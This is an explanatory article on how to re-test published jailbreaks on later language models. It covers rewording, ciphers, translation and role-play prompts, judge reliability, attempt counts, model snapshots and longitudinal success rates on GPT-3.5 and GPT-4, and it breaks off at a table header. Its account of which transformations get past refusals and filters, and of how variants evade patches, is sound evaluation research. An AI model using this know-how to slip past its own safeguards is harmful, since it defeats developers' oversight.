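# Re-testing published transformation jailbreaks on successor language models

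## What is a transformation jailbreak, and what counts as re-testing one?

A transformation jailbreak is a fixed, reusable way of rewriting any harmful request so that a language model answers what it would refuse if asked plainly. The rewriting changes the request's form but not its meaning. Jailbreaks in general are tricks that get around a model's refusals. Users began trading them soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers have published new ones ever since. Developers read the same papers and update their models. Finding out whether an update worked requires trying the published attack again on a later model, and the result depends a good deal on the test method.

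The published transformations fall into four families. Rewording changes the request's grammar or vocabulary but keeps it in ordinary language, for example by putting it in the past tense. Ciphers and encodings, such as Morse code, replace the request's characters according to a rule. ASCII art draws a sensitive word as a picture made of keyboard characters, so the word never appears in the text. Translation puts the request into another language, often a low-resource one (one with little text in the training data), such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

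Once someone has worked out any of these transformations, anyone can apply it to any request with little effort, using only a chat window. Some other attacks need access to an open model's internals, which a program uses to compute, step by step, a string of characters that breaks down refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword requests into the past tense and saw little value in using a better model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers, and all 28 use templates that can be filled in without a language model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considers "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many queries, the most likely to enable real-world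 harm.

### Why refusal training misses a change of form

Developers first pretrain a chatbot to predict text from a very large, varied collection, which teaches it languages, programming and file formats. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. To teach refusal, they show it harmful requests paired with refusals, reward refusals in reinforcement learning, and sometimes train it on attacks directly. Nobody can write down every wording of every harmful request, so, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out, this training relies on the model generalising from a few examples of each kind of harm.

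The usual explanation for why safety training fails comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. In the first, competing objectives, the attacker sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, for example by dictating how the reply must begin. The second, mismatched generalisation, underlies most transformations. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so the model gains abilities that no refusal example covers. An attacker can therefore write a request in a form that the model understands but has not learned to refuse.

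Wei and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from testing GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 32 harmful prompts drawn from the developers' own safety testing. They sent the prompts in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them. 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer, and 3% were harmful answers. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%, against 3% when the prompts were in plain text. That is a difference of only about ten prompts, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the increase is hard to dismiss. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that a bigger model may be open to more attacks, and guessed that GPT-5 might follow a simple cipher that GPT-4 could not reliably read. A re-test can therefore find a successor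 more vulnerable than the model it replaced.

This account remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models they tested and claimed only "indirect confirmation". Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a "prominent hypothesis" and said the specific causes were insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the hypothesis to combinations of techniques, proposing that a model may resist each technique alone but fail when they are combined.

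One result is also hard to explain by mismatched generalisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, yet their own attack, which stays in English and only changes the tense, succeeded on most of the models they tried. If only distance from the training examples mattered, switching to a foreign language should work better than changing the tense. They suggest that models represent a sentence and its translation similarly, but need distinct representations for the past and present tenses. That is also a guess, so mismatched generalisation is better at explaining why a transformation succeeded than at predicting which one will.

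### Requests, judges and success rates

Call the harmful request $R$ and the transformation $T$. The attacker sends the prompt $P = T(R)$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define success by a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak:

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), R) = \text{YES}$$

The judge compares the reply with the original request $R$, not the disguised version, so a model that misreads a cipher and replies about something else does not count as jailbroken.

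The baseline is the direct request, the case where $P = R$. R2D2, an open model that its makers had hardened against one particular attack, answered 23% of direct requests in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, while most of the other models answered 0% or 1%. A jailbreak success rate of 25% would therefore be a serious finding on GPT-4o but barely above the baseline on R2D2.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share for which the judge says the attack worked, but the share of what varies. Some studies count attempts. Others count requests and give the attacker several tries at each, scoring a request as broken if any try succeeds. The second number climbs quickly. If every attempt had an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

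$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

so a 5% chance per attempt becomes 64% over twenty. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests give way almost at once and others never do. The past-tense attack broke 57% of requests on GPT-4o with one attempt and 88% with twenty, where independence would have predicted practically all of them. Even so, nobody can compare a one-attempt figure from one year with a twenty-attempt figure from the next.

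Studies also differ in how they judge replies. Wei and colleagues read about 5,500 replies themselves and sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, without checking whether the answers were accurate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-4, Llama-3 70B (an open model from Meta) and a simple rule, side by side. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that evaluators define success differently and that one may reject a response another accepts.

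### Which model is answering?

A successor model is a later version of the same model or a later generation from the same developer. Researchers usually access both old and new models through an API, which lets a program send prompts to a named model and receive replies. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed version that researchers can still call after newer versions appear. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page lists snapshots from May, August and November 2024. It also lists the alias "gpt-4o", a name that OpenAI can point to any snapshot.

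Providers often change which model an alias points to. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a new model behind the alias "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a name ending in "latest". These changes are public, but the code that calls the alias stays the same, so a study that ran over several weeks may have tested two models under one name. Dated names can also be redirected. In May 2025 Google redirected a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview name that included a March date to a newer version. In March 2026 it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed the old name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so anyone who re-tested "Gemini 3 Pro" under that name in April was testing its successor.

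A true snapshot fixes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but not everything around them. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a model ID never change, but allows for changes in the surrounding infrastructure, including the safety classifiers, which are separate filters that screen traffic for misuse. An attack could therefore stop working on a snapshot even though its weights have not changed since the original study.

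Developers also retire old snapshots. OpenAI will shut down the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, after which outside researchers who want to compare a new result with the old model will mostly have to rely on the published figure. Developers' own comparisons can have a similar problem, as the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that OpenAI's scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those it scored at launch.

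### Replay, re-run and adaptive attack

The simplest way to re-test an attack is a replay, in which a researcher sends the exact prompts saved from an earlier study to a later model. $P$ stays the same and only the model changes, so a replay shows only whether those particular prompts still work on the new model.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did something close to this with strings from JailbreakBench, an earlier benchmark both had helped build. A program had computed each string to make Vicuna, a small open model, answer one particular request. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the strings succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% to GPT-4o. They took the drop as a sign that developers patch known attacks in later models while new attacks keep working, and their own rewording attack succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o with the same judge. But strings tuned to one model may carry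 over less well to a newer one even without a patch.

Replays also have a selection problem, since people mostly save the prompts that worked. In its system card, OpenAI reports a test on a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to jailbreak past GPT models. The older models refuse less often on this set, which OpenAI says "is expected", so part of the newest model's lead comes from how the prompts were selected. To check that what the new model learned generalizes beyond the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data.

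In a re-run, the researcher applies the same method $T$ again and sends the new prompts to the later model. This shows whether the weakness behind the attack is still there, regardless of whether the old prompts still work. *JailMeter* (2026) re-runs 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, with the direct request as baseline. Some transformations, such as a fixed cipher, always turn the same request into the same string, so re-running them on the old requests is the same as a replay. Rewording by a language model gives a different prompt each time, so the later model could have learned to refuse the saved prompts and still answer new ones.

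An adaptive attack changes its prompt in response to the model's refusals. It shows what a determined person could get out of the model, which matters most for safety, but it is the least informative test of any single published method because the attacker can abandon that method. Wei and colleagues approximated such an attacker by counting a request as broken if any of 28 methods worked. On their 32 prompts, this gave a success rate of 100% for both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, although no single method did better than 94% on GPT-4 or 84% on Claude. Their simulated attacker has a long list of methods but doesn't learn from refusals. OpenAI now tests with attackers that probe the model over several turns and adjust their strategy. It gives them $n$ attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$.

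A successful replay is enough to show that the old prompts still work and take no skill to use. If the replay fails, we can conclude very little until somebody has tried a re-run, and even if that also fails, a small variation might still get through.

### Where a deployed system can stop an attack

The model's training is only the first of several places where an attack can fail, so a refusal may have another source. Newer models also reason before they answer, and OpenAI trains its own to apply its safety policies as they reason. But in summaries of the o1 models' reasoning, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found cases where the model recognised that a past-tense request might be harmful and still answered it as a historical question.

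An input filter is a separate program that checks a request before it reaches the model. Transformations can get past it too: the filters on o1 blocked 78% of direct requests on average and 27% of the past-tense versions. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out the general problem that a filter weaker than the model it protects cannot flag an encoded request it cannot decode. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

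An output filter inspects the reply instead. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think this is easier, since a harmful answer has to contain the harmful material however the question was disguised. An attacker who also gets the model to encode its reply removes some of that advantage. Filters can make a large difference. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

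Which of these layers a test covers depends on who runs it. OpenAI's system card reports jailbreak tests on the main model without its production safeguards and describes them as measuring "one layer". An outside researcher tests whatever layers the developer has active at the time, and often cannot tell which one refused the request.

The last place is the user's account. Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban users who break its rules, and it banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds between January and June 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model itself refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of harmful prompts from one account could also be assessed as higher risk, and would then be testing a stricter system than a new user gets.

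## When does a lower success rate mean that an attack has stopped working?

Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeded on 88% of requests to one model, and a re-test a year later reports 40% on its successor. The developer may have fixed the weakness. But the re-test may also have used a stricter judge, allowed fewer attempts, chosen other requests or rebuilt the attack badly, and any of these could lower the success rate even if the successor is just as vulnerable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. They use the analogy of a drug trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. They find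 that jailbreak comparisons commonly use success rates that estimate different quantities.

### The judge

*JailMeter* applies several judges to the same replies, which shows how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. It tested 11 published attacks on GPT-4o mini with 60 harmful questions, discarded replies that contained stock refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. A reply counted as a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely, clearly and on topic. Three people separately labelled a sample of 100 and mostly agreed (Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

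The team then scored the 330 replies with eight existing judges. One uses the instructions from the past-tense paper. Another, from the JailbreakRadar benchmark, tends to accept any affirmative reply, whether or not it contains what the attacker asked for. A third, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), gives refusals zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are. In the table, precision is the share of replies a judge marked as successes that the human labellers also marked as successes. Recall is the share of the human labellers' successes that the judge caught. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

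| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% | 92% |
| Past-tense paper | 69.39% | 39.86% | 75.34% | 42% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% | 8% |
| *JailMeter*'s own | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% | 22% |
| Human labellers | | | | 22% |

If a paper used the first of these judges and someone re-tested the attack with StrongREJECT's judge, they would report that the attack had almost stopped working, even though the replies had not changed.

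Accuracy is a poor guide here. People rejected 257 of the 330 replies, so a judge that always answered "no" would be 77.88% accurate, compared with 69.39% for the past-tense judge. The past-tense judge is still more useful, since it caught 55 of the 73 real successes, but it also accepted 83 replies that people rejected. *JailMeter* ran that judge's instructions on GPT-4o mini, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-4, so the 69.39% doesn't carry over exactly to their results. Their three judges measured success rates of 88%, 65% and 73% for the same attack on GPT-4o.

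These are also hard cases. An ordinary test includes many flat refusals, on which most judges agree, and *JailMeter*'s own judge had an advantage because its makers wrote the labelling criterion. Souly and colleagues found almost no bias in StrongREJECT on 1,361 replies that five people had each rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored them 0.012 too high on average, compared with 0.484 for the simplest method, a search for refusal phrases.

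Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula for what an imperfect judge does to a success rate. If $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{reported ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

*JailMeter*'s counts give the past-tense judge a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 32%. Suppose a successor model lowers the true success rate from 60% to 10% by giving vague answers instead of refusing. The judge would report a fall from 58% to 37%. If every answer became useless, it would still report 32%.

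*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends correcting the reported ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies this correction to published kinds of attack. But precision depends on how often the attack really works, so it can change between models. In the example above, it is 78% on the old model and 21% on the new one. Using the old model's precision would correct the new model's ASR from 37% to 28%, but the true rate is 10%. People therefore need to label a sample of replies from both models.

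Nguyen and colleagues found that judges disagreed most about the translation attack. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests each. For the translation attack, they tried four low-resource languages per request and counted the best result. Its success rate over the 150 request-model pairs was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. When they read the 50 replies the classifier's scorer had picked for Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it.

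The judges also have no consistent order from lenient to strict. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the StrongREJECT judge against independent labels, so they can show that the judges disagree but not always which one is wrong.

A new model's style can also mislead a judge. Gao added harmless framing around unchanged harmful text, which reversed the verdicts of every general chat model he tested as a judge, in 57% to 100% of cases. A single refusal sentence at the front reversed them in 39% to 88% of cases. A judge could therefore record a refusal when a successor opens with a warning and then answers in full.

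*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four dedicated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy often dropped close to chance across attacks and models. The human labels covered only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the easy refusals, so this result too is about hard cases.

The judge can also go out of date. When *JailMeter* replaced the model behind StrongREJECT's instructions with GPT-5.1, the judge's precision and recall fell to zero, apparently because the stronger model applied strict criteria even more strictly. A re-test that keeps the instructions but updates the model therefore uses a different judge.

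### The number of attempts

The past-tense attack's rise on GPT-4o, from 57% of requests at one attempt to 88% at twenty, is slow. With an independent 57% chance each time, the third attempt would already have taken it past 90%:

$$1 - 0.43^2 \approx 82\%, \qquad 1 - 0.43^3 \approx 92\%$$

None of the twenty rewordings worked for twelve of the 100 requests. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's curves, the success rate often began to level off after about ten attempts.

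Comparing a one-attempt re-test of an unchanged GPT-4o with the twenty-attempt figure would therefore show a fall of 31 points. Repeated attempts can also hide a partial fix. If a developer cut the chance of success per attempt from 50% to 10%, the ASR over twenty independent attempts would only fall from almost 100% to 88%. The twenty-attempt figure is the better guide to what a patient attacker can achieve, while the one-attempt figure is better for detecting a partial fix. A researcher who saves the result of every attempt can report both.

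More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it counts 1% of failed replies as successes, and its errors are independent. Twenty attempts per request against a perfectly safe model would produce an ASR of $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. This matters most for attacks that work by repetition. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that one such attack, which tries up to 10,000 small variations of a request, owed a disproportionate part of its success to the judge's false positives.

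The direct request should get as many tries as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of their 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no attack and at an ordinary randomness setting. With one try per request, none succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 tries, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% under the search for refusal phrases, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT instructions. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. If an attack gets 100 tries and the direct request gets one, much of the difference between their success rates may come from the extra tries.

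The rules on attempts can change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, under the StrongREJECT instructions, an iterative rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and the fiction attack on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack up to five candidate replies per request, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the fiction attack on 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the change in the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

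### What zero successes can rule out

A re-test with no successes looks conclusive, but the number of requests limits what it can rule out. If an attack works on a share $p$ of requests, the chance that it fails on all of 100 independently chosen ones is $(1-p)^{100}$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, set this chance to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

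Zero successes in 100 requests is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of requests, which gives 6% for Nguyen and colleagues' 50 requests and 1% for the 313 in Souly and colleagues' set. A rate of 3% still matters to an attacker who can retry. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success and attempts were independent, twenty attempts would break 46% of requests. In practice, the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts, as the past-tense figures show, but we can't measure how much more slowly from a single pass over 100 requests.

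A partial fall in the success rate can also be due to chance. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 5 percentage points in the worst case, with 90% confidence. By the same formula, the margin of error is about 8 points for 100 requests and about 12 points for the difference between two such rates. A fall from 57% to 47% between two separate sets of 100 requests could therefore be chance.

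### The requests and the rebuilt attack

The choice of requests also affects the result. Souly and colleagues found many weak entries in the sets that earlier papers had used. In AdvBench, one of the most popular, 24 of the 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a model that handles this one topic well gets credit 24 times. Another set asks about marijuana edibles, and GPT-4 readily answers because they are legal in many places. No fix will bring the ASR to zero on a request that the developer never meant the model to refuse. The mix of topics also matters, because the past-tense attack worked almost every time on hacking and fraud but less often on harassment.

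Re-running an attack also means rebuilding it, often from a paper that leaves out details. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, rebuilt 30 published attacks using one language model to plan the implementation from the paper, another to write the code, and a third to check the code against the plan. They tested each attack in conditions as close as possible to the original paper's. On average the rebuilt attacks came within 0.26 points of the reported ASR.

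That average makes the method look more accurate than it is, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. The past-tense attack scored 83.9% against the published 88.0%, but chance alone could produce that difference with 100 requests. Fang and colleagues also gave a second round of repairs only to attacks that had fallen more than 10 points short. This makes sense if the aim is to get a working attack, but it raises the average. They attribute the largest overshoots partly to better retries when a reply was invalid or the model refused early, which is a change in the attempt budget.

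A re-test is least reliable when the original paper comes without code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks twice, once from the paper's text alone and once with access to the original code as well. The mean ASR was 66.5% from the text and 86.3% with the code, against 77.0% in the papers. These five included the attacks with the largest gains, so the gap is probably smaller for most others. But a researcher who worked from the text alone would have found a drop of about 10 points on the same model the papers had tested, and could easily have mistaken it for an improvement by the developer. Access to the code added 48.6 points for one complicated attack but only 5.3 for one that is little more than a template, so simple transformations should suffer less from missing code.

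### Whether the answer is any use

A model can stop refusing and still give the attacker nothing of value. The difficulty is that few people can check whether, say, instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions whose answers they knew. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or biology, attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack costs:

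$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Accuracy after the jailbreak was measured only on questions that the model did not refuse, which separates the quality of the answers from how often the attack obtained them.

The loss of accuracy varied widely across the eight attacks. Filling the prompt with examples of the model answering forbidden questions barely reduced accuracy, while one attack that repeatedly rewrites the question reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Translating the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili reduced accuracy on the hardest mathematics by more than 40%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama lost about as much accuracy as the smaller models.

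*The Jailbreak Tax* also includes a test closer to real safety training. Math problems were reworded to be about bombs or drugs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Attacks got past the refusals in over 99% of cases, but accuracy dropped by up to 26% compared with the same problems about unicorns and potions.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to truly harmful requests. *JailMeter* objects that mathematics and biology questions may not represent what attackers want. Souly and colleagues had earlier run 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model whose makers had removed its safety training. Since Dolphin refuses nothing, any loss of quality had to come from the attack's effect on its abilities. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to reduce quality the most, a pattern that Nikolić and colleagues did not find among their eight. These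 findings may not apply to the strongest models, since the more recent *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports that those models lose little capability.

In a re-test, the attack success rate (ASR) can therefore change for reasons unrelated to refusal. If the judge counts only useful answers as successes, ASR may rise only because the successor decodes the transformed prompts better, as GPT-4 did with Base64, or fall only because it loses track of the request.

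### A sound re-test

In a sound design, the researcher tests fixed snapshots of the old and new models in the same weeks with the same settings, and uses a fixed snapshot of the judge. If the developer has retired the old model, the researcher should copy the original study's judge and attempt budget as closely as possible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful queries to judge often got accounts suspended, so anyone who tests such models should also record where a run broke off.

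Each harmful request goes to both models in two forms, plain and transformed, with the same number of attempts for each. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test built for the industry consortium MLCommons, also compares direct requests with attacks. Its "Resilience Gap" is the share of safe replies to direct requests minus the share under attack. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Without the results for direct requests, a reader would attribute the full 18.65% to the attack.

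Testing the same requests on both models also makes a real difference easier to detect, provided that the researcher records the result for each request. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 57 of 100 requests with the old model and 45 with the new one. Judging by the totals alone, the drop could well be due to chance. But suppose that 15 of the requests succeeded only on the old model and three only on the new one. If the models were equally vulnerable, a split at least that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time.

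The judge's labels should be compared with human labels on a sample of replies from each model. Gao recommends reporting the judge's precision and recall on such a sample, and Nguyen and colleagues add that the sample should cover the languages and answer styles that occur in the test. It should also include some replies that the judge labeled as failed attacks, because otherwise nobody can tell how many successes the judge missed.

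Testers can find out why a model fails to answer transformed harmful requests by putting harmless requests through the same transformation, as Souly and colleagues did with general-knowledge questions on GPT-4o. If the new model answers the harmless questions correctly and refuses the harmful ones, it understands the disguised requests. If it refuses both, it is reacting to the form, and the fix also causes refusals for ordinary users who write that way. If it garbles both, it cannot read the transformation, and a more capable successor may be vulnerable again. Three of the eight models tested by Maple and colleagues gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to direct requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models were robust, failed to understand the disguised prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, or whether the judge had made errors.

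Finally, a re-test should include new variants of the attack as well as the published form. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of attack, one of which teaches the model a made-up code, under many settings. In both families, the best single setting failed on some requests that other settings succeeded on, so a developer who defends only against the published setting may leave the model vulnerable on those requests. The variants should change details that don't affect the meaning, such as a cipher's key or a template's wording, and the researcher should choose them before seeing any results. If the published form now fails but the variants succeed about as often as they do on the old model, the developer has fixed only the published form, and the attack still works with other settings.

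## How quickly did published jailbreaks fade on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

Few researchers have repeated the same attacks on one product over time. The best record covers OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Most of the jailbreak prompts people were sharing stopped working on GPT-3.5 within about a year. They failed abruptly, when OpenAI replaced one model version with another. Results on GPT-4 changed less evenly, and one attack worked better on a later version than on any earlier one.

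### Three snapshots of 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They collected 100 questions that a model should not answer directly and sent each one both on its own and inside a role-play prompt that asks the model to act as a character without rules. They used the role-play prompt with the most votes on a website that collected jailbreaks, and labelled the replies by hand.

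GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions inside the role-play prompt in March and 31% in June, while its answers to direct requests fell from 21% to 5%. GPT-3.5 hardly changed. It answered 100% of the questions inside the prompt in March and 96% in June, while its answers to direct requests rose from 2% to 8%. With 100 questions, both changes in GPT-3.5 could be chance.

Chen and colleagues think that OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer, but their other tests suggest a broader change. GPT-4 answered 98% of the questions in an opinion survey in March and 22% in June. It also became much worse at following instructions about format. When told to give its answer as a yes or no in square brackets, it did so correctly 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. A role-play prompt is a long set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may drop the role even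 if nobody set out to block that prompt.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used far more prompts and one more snapshot. The researchers gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped similar texts. They tried prompts from the 11 main groups, plus 129 from smaller ones, on the GPT-3.5 snapshots of 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. Their questions covered 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted.

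Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, ran prompts from the same collection on the same three snapshots, with 390 questions from the same source. Shen and colleagues reported the average success rate per attempt, whereas Takemoto tried 24 collected prompts on each question and counted a success if any worked. He also tested his own attack, in which a language model keeps rewording the question in milder terms, for up to 25 attempts. The last two rows of the table are Takemoto's results, and the others are from Shen and colleagues.

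| Test on GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, share of attempts | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Prompts from the main groups, share of attempts | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Most effective prompts from the main groups | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Prompts from smaller groups, share of attempts | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Collected prompts, share of questions broken by any of 24 | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
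| Fresh rewordings, share of questions broken within 25 attempts | over 80% | over 80% | 81.0% |

On the November snapshot, a typical jailbreak prompt was much less effective than asking directly. The model refused many of these prompts even when the question inside was simple arithmetic, which suggests a defence that recognises the text of the jailbreak prompt.

The direct requests succeeded so often because many of the questions are not very harmful. The March snapshot of GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the plain questions about political lobbying and 78% of those asking for a legal opinion, but 5% of those about illegal activity and under 1% of those about fraud. The collected prompts raised the rates to 52% for illegal activity and 63% for fraud.

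Takemoto's 51.3% for November is much higher than Shen and colleagues' 10.3%, mostly because of the scoring and the easy questions. Direct requests succeeded on 34.4% of his questions when each got 25 attempts, nearly as many as the attacks got. In November, the collected prompts still worked on every question about political lobbying and legal opinions, but on only 10% of those about illegal activity and 7% of those about fraud. On a second set of 50 more plainly harmful requests, the collected prompts worked on 8% and the fresh rewordings on 80%.

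Takemoto's success rate in March was only nine points above Shen and colleagues' average for single attempts, although 24 attempts per question should have put it far higher. The two studies must also have differed in which prompts they used or how they judged the replies, so only the direction of change is comparable.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether small changes would make the prompts that had failed in November work again. Paraphrasing the prompts or altering a few words raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. This is well below June's 67%, but it means that part of the fall by November applied only to the prompts' exact wording. Three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded on more than 80% of attempts without any changes.

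Takemoto replayed the collected prompts but re-ran the rewording attack on each snapshot, with the snapshot under attack doing its own rewording. This gave the re-run an advantage over a replay. When a different model wrote the rewordings for GPT-3.5, the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 65%. Even so, GPT-3.5 remained vulnerable to milder wording throughout the period when most of the popular prompts failed.

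### A test every two weeks

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated their jailbreak tests every two weeks in early 2024, which gave a more continuous record than snapshots months apart. Their study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, later renamed JailbreakRadar, used 160 questions on 16 forbidden topics and attacks that need only a way to send prompts and read replies. Some attacks were role-play prompts. Others disguised the request, for example by encoding it in Base64, translating it into Zulu or splitting it into fragments. A third group was automated and could revise a prompt up to 50 times per question.

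Chu and colleagues accessed GPT-3.5 through the alias gpt-3.5-turbo. On 16 February 2024 OpenAI switched that alias from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024, and all but one of the attacks began to succeed less often. The role-play prompts and most of the disguises effectively stopped working. Three automated attacks, which keep changing the prompt until one works, stayed fairly stable.

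Base64's success rate on GPT-3.5 had little room to fall. In the main comparison it had worked on only 14% of questions, compared with 44% for direct requests, because the model was bad at reading it. Zulu is a more informative test of fading, since it had worked on 79%.

Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the question, and its judgments may be unreliable. It agreed with human labellers on 94.84% of 640 randomly chosen replies, but it was far too lenient on the harder replies in *JailMeter*. A lenient judge is more likely to hide a decline than to create a false one, so the fall on GPT-3.5 is probably real and may be larger than measured.

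Results on GPT-4 were steadier, with only small declines for one role-play prompt and for Base64. Stable results were to be expected, because the alias "gpt-4" pointed to the June 2023 snapshot for the whole period, so Chu and colleagues were repeatedly testing the same weights. The test did not cover the newer versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had by then released under other names.

They attribute the small shifts between updates to minor changes by OpenAI. Chance could explain the shifts equally well, since a success rate measured on 160 questions has a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points.

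### Attacks that recovered

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) did test the newer versions, and a later extension added models from 2025. The study ran three automated attacks on ten OpenAI snapshots. One mutates existing jailbreak templates, and the other two have a language model rewrite the prompt in response to the target's replies. All three are adaptive, so the prompts differ between snapshots. The paper reports how often the model refused, and the table converts this into the share of requests on which the attack worked.

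| Snapshot | Template mutation | Iterative rewriting | Rewriting with a search tree |
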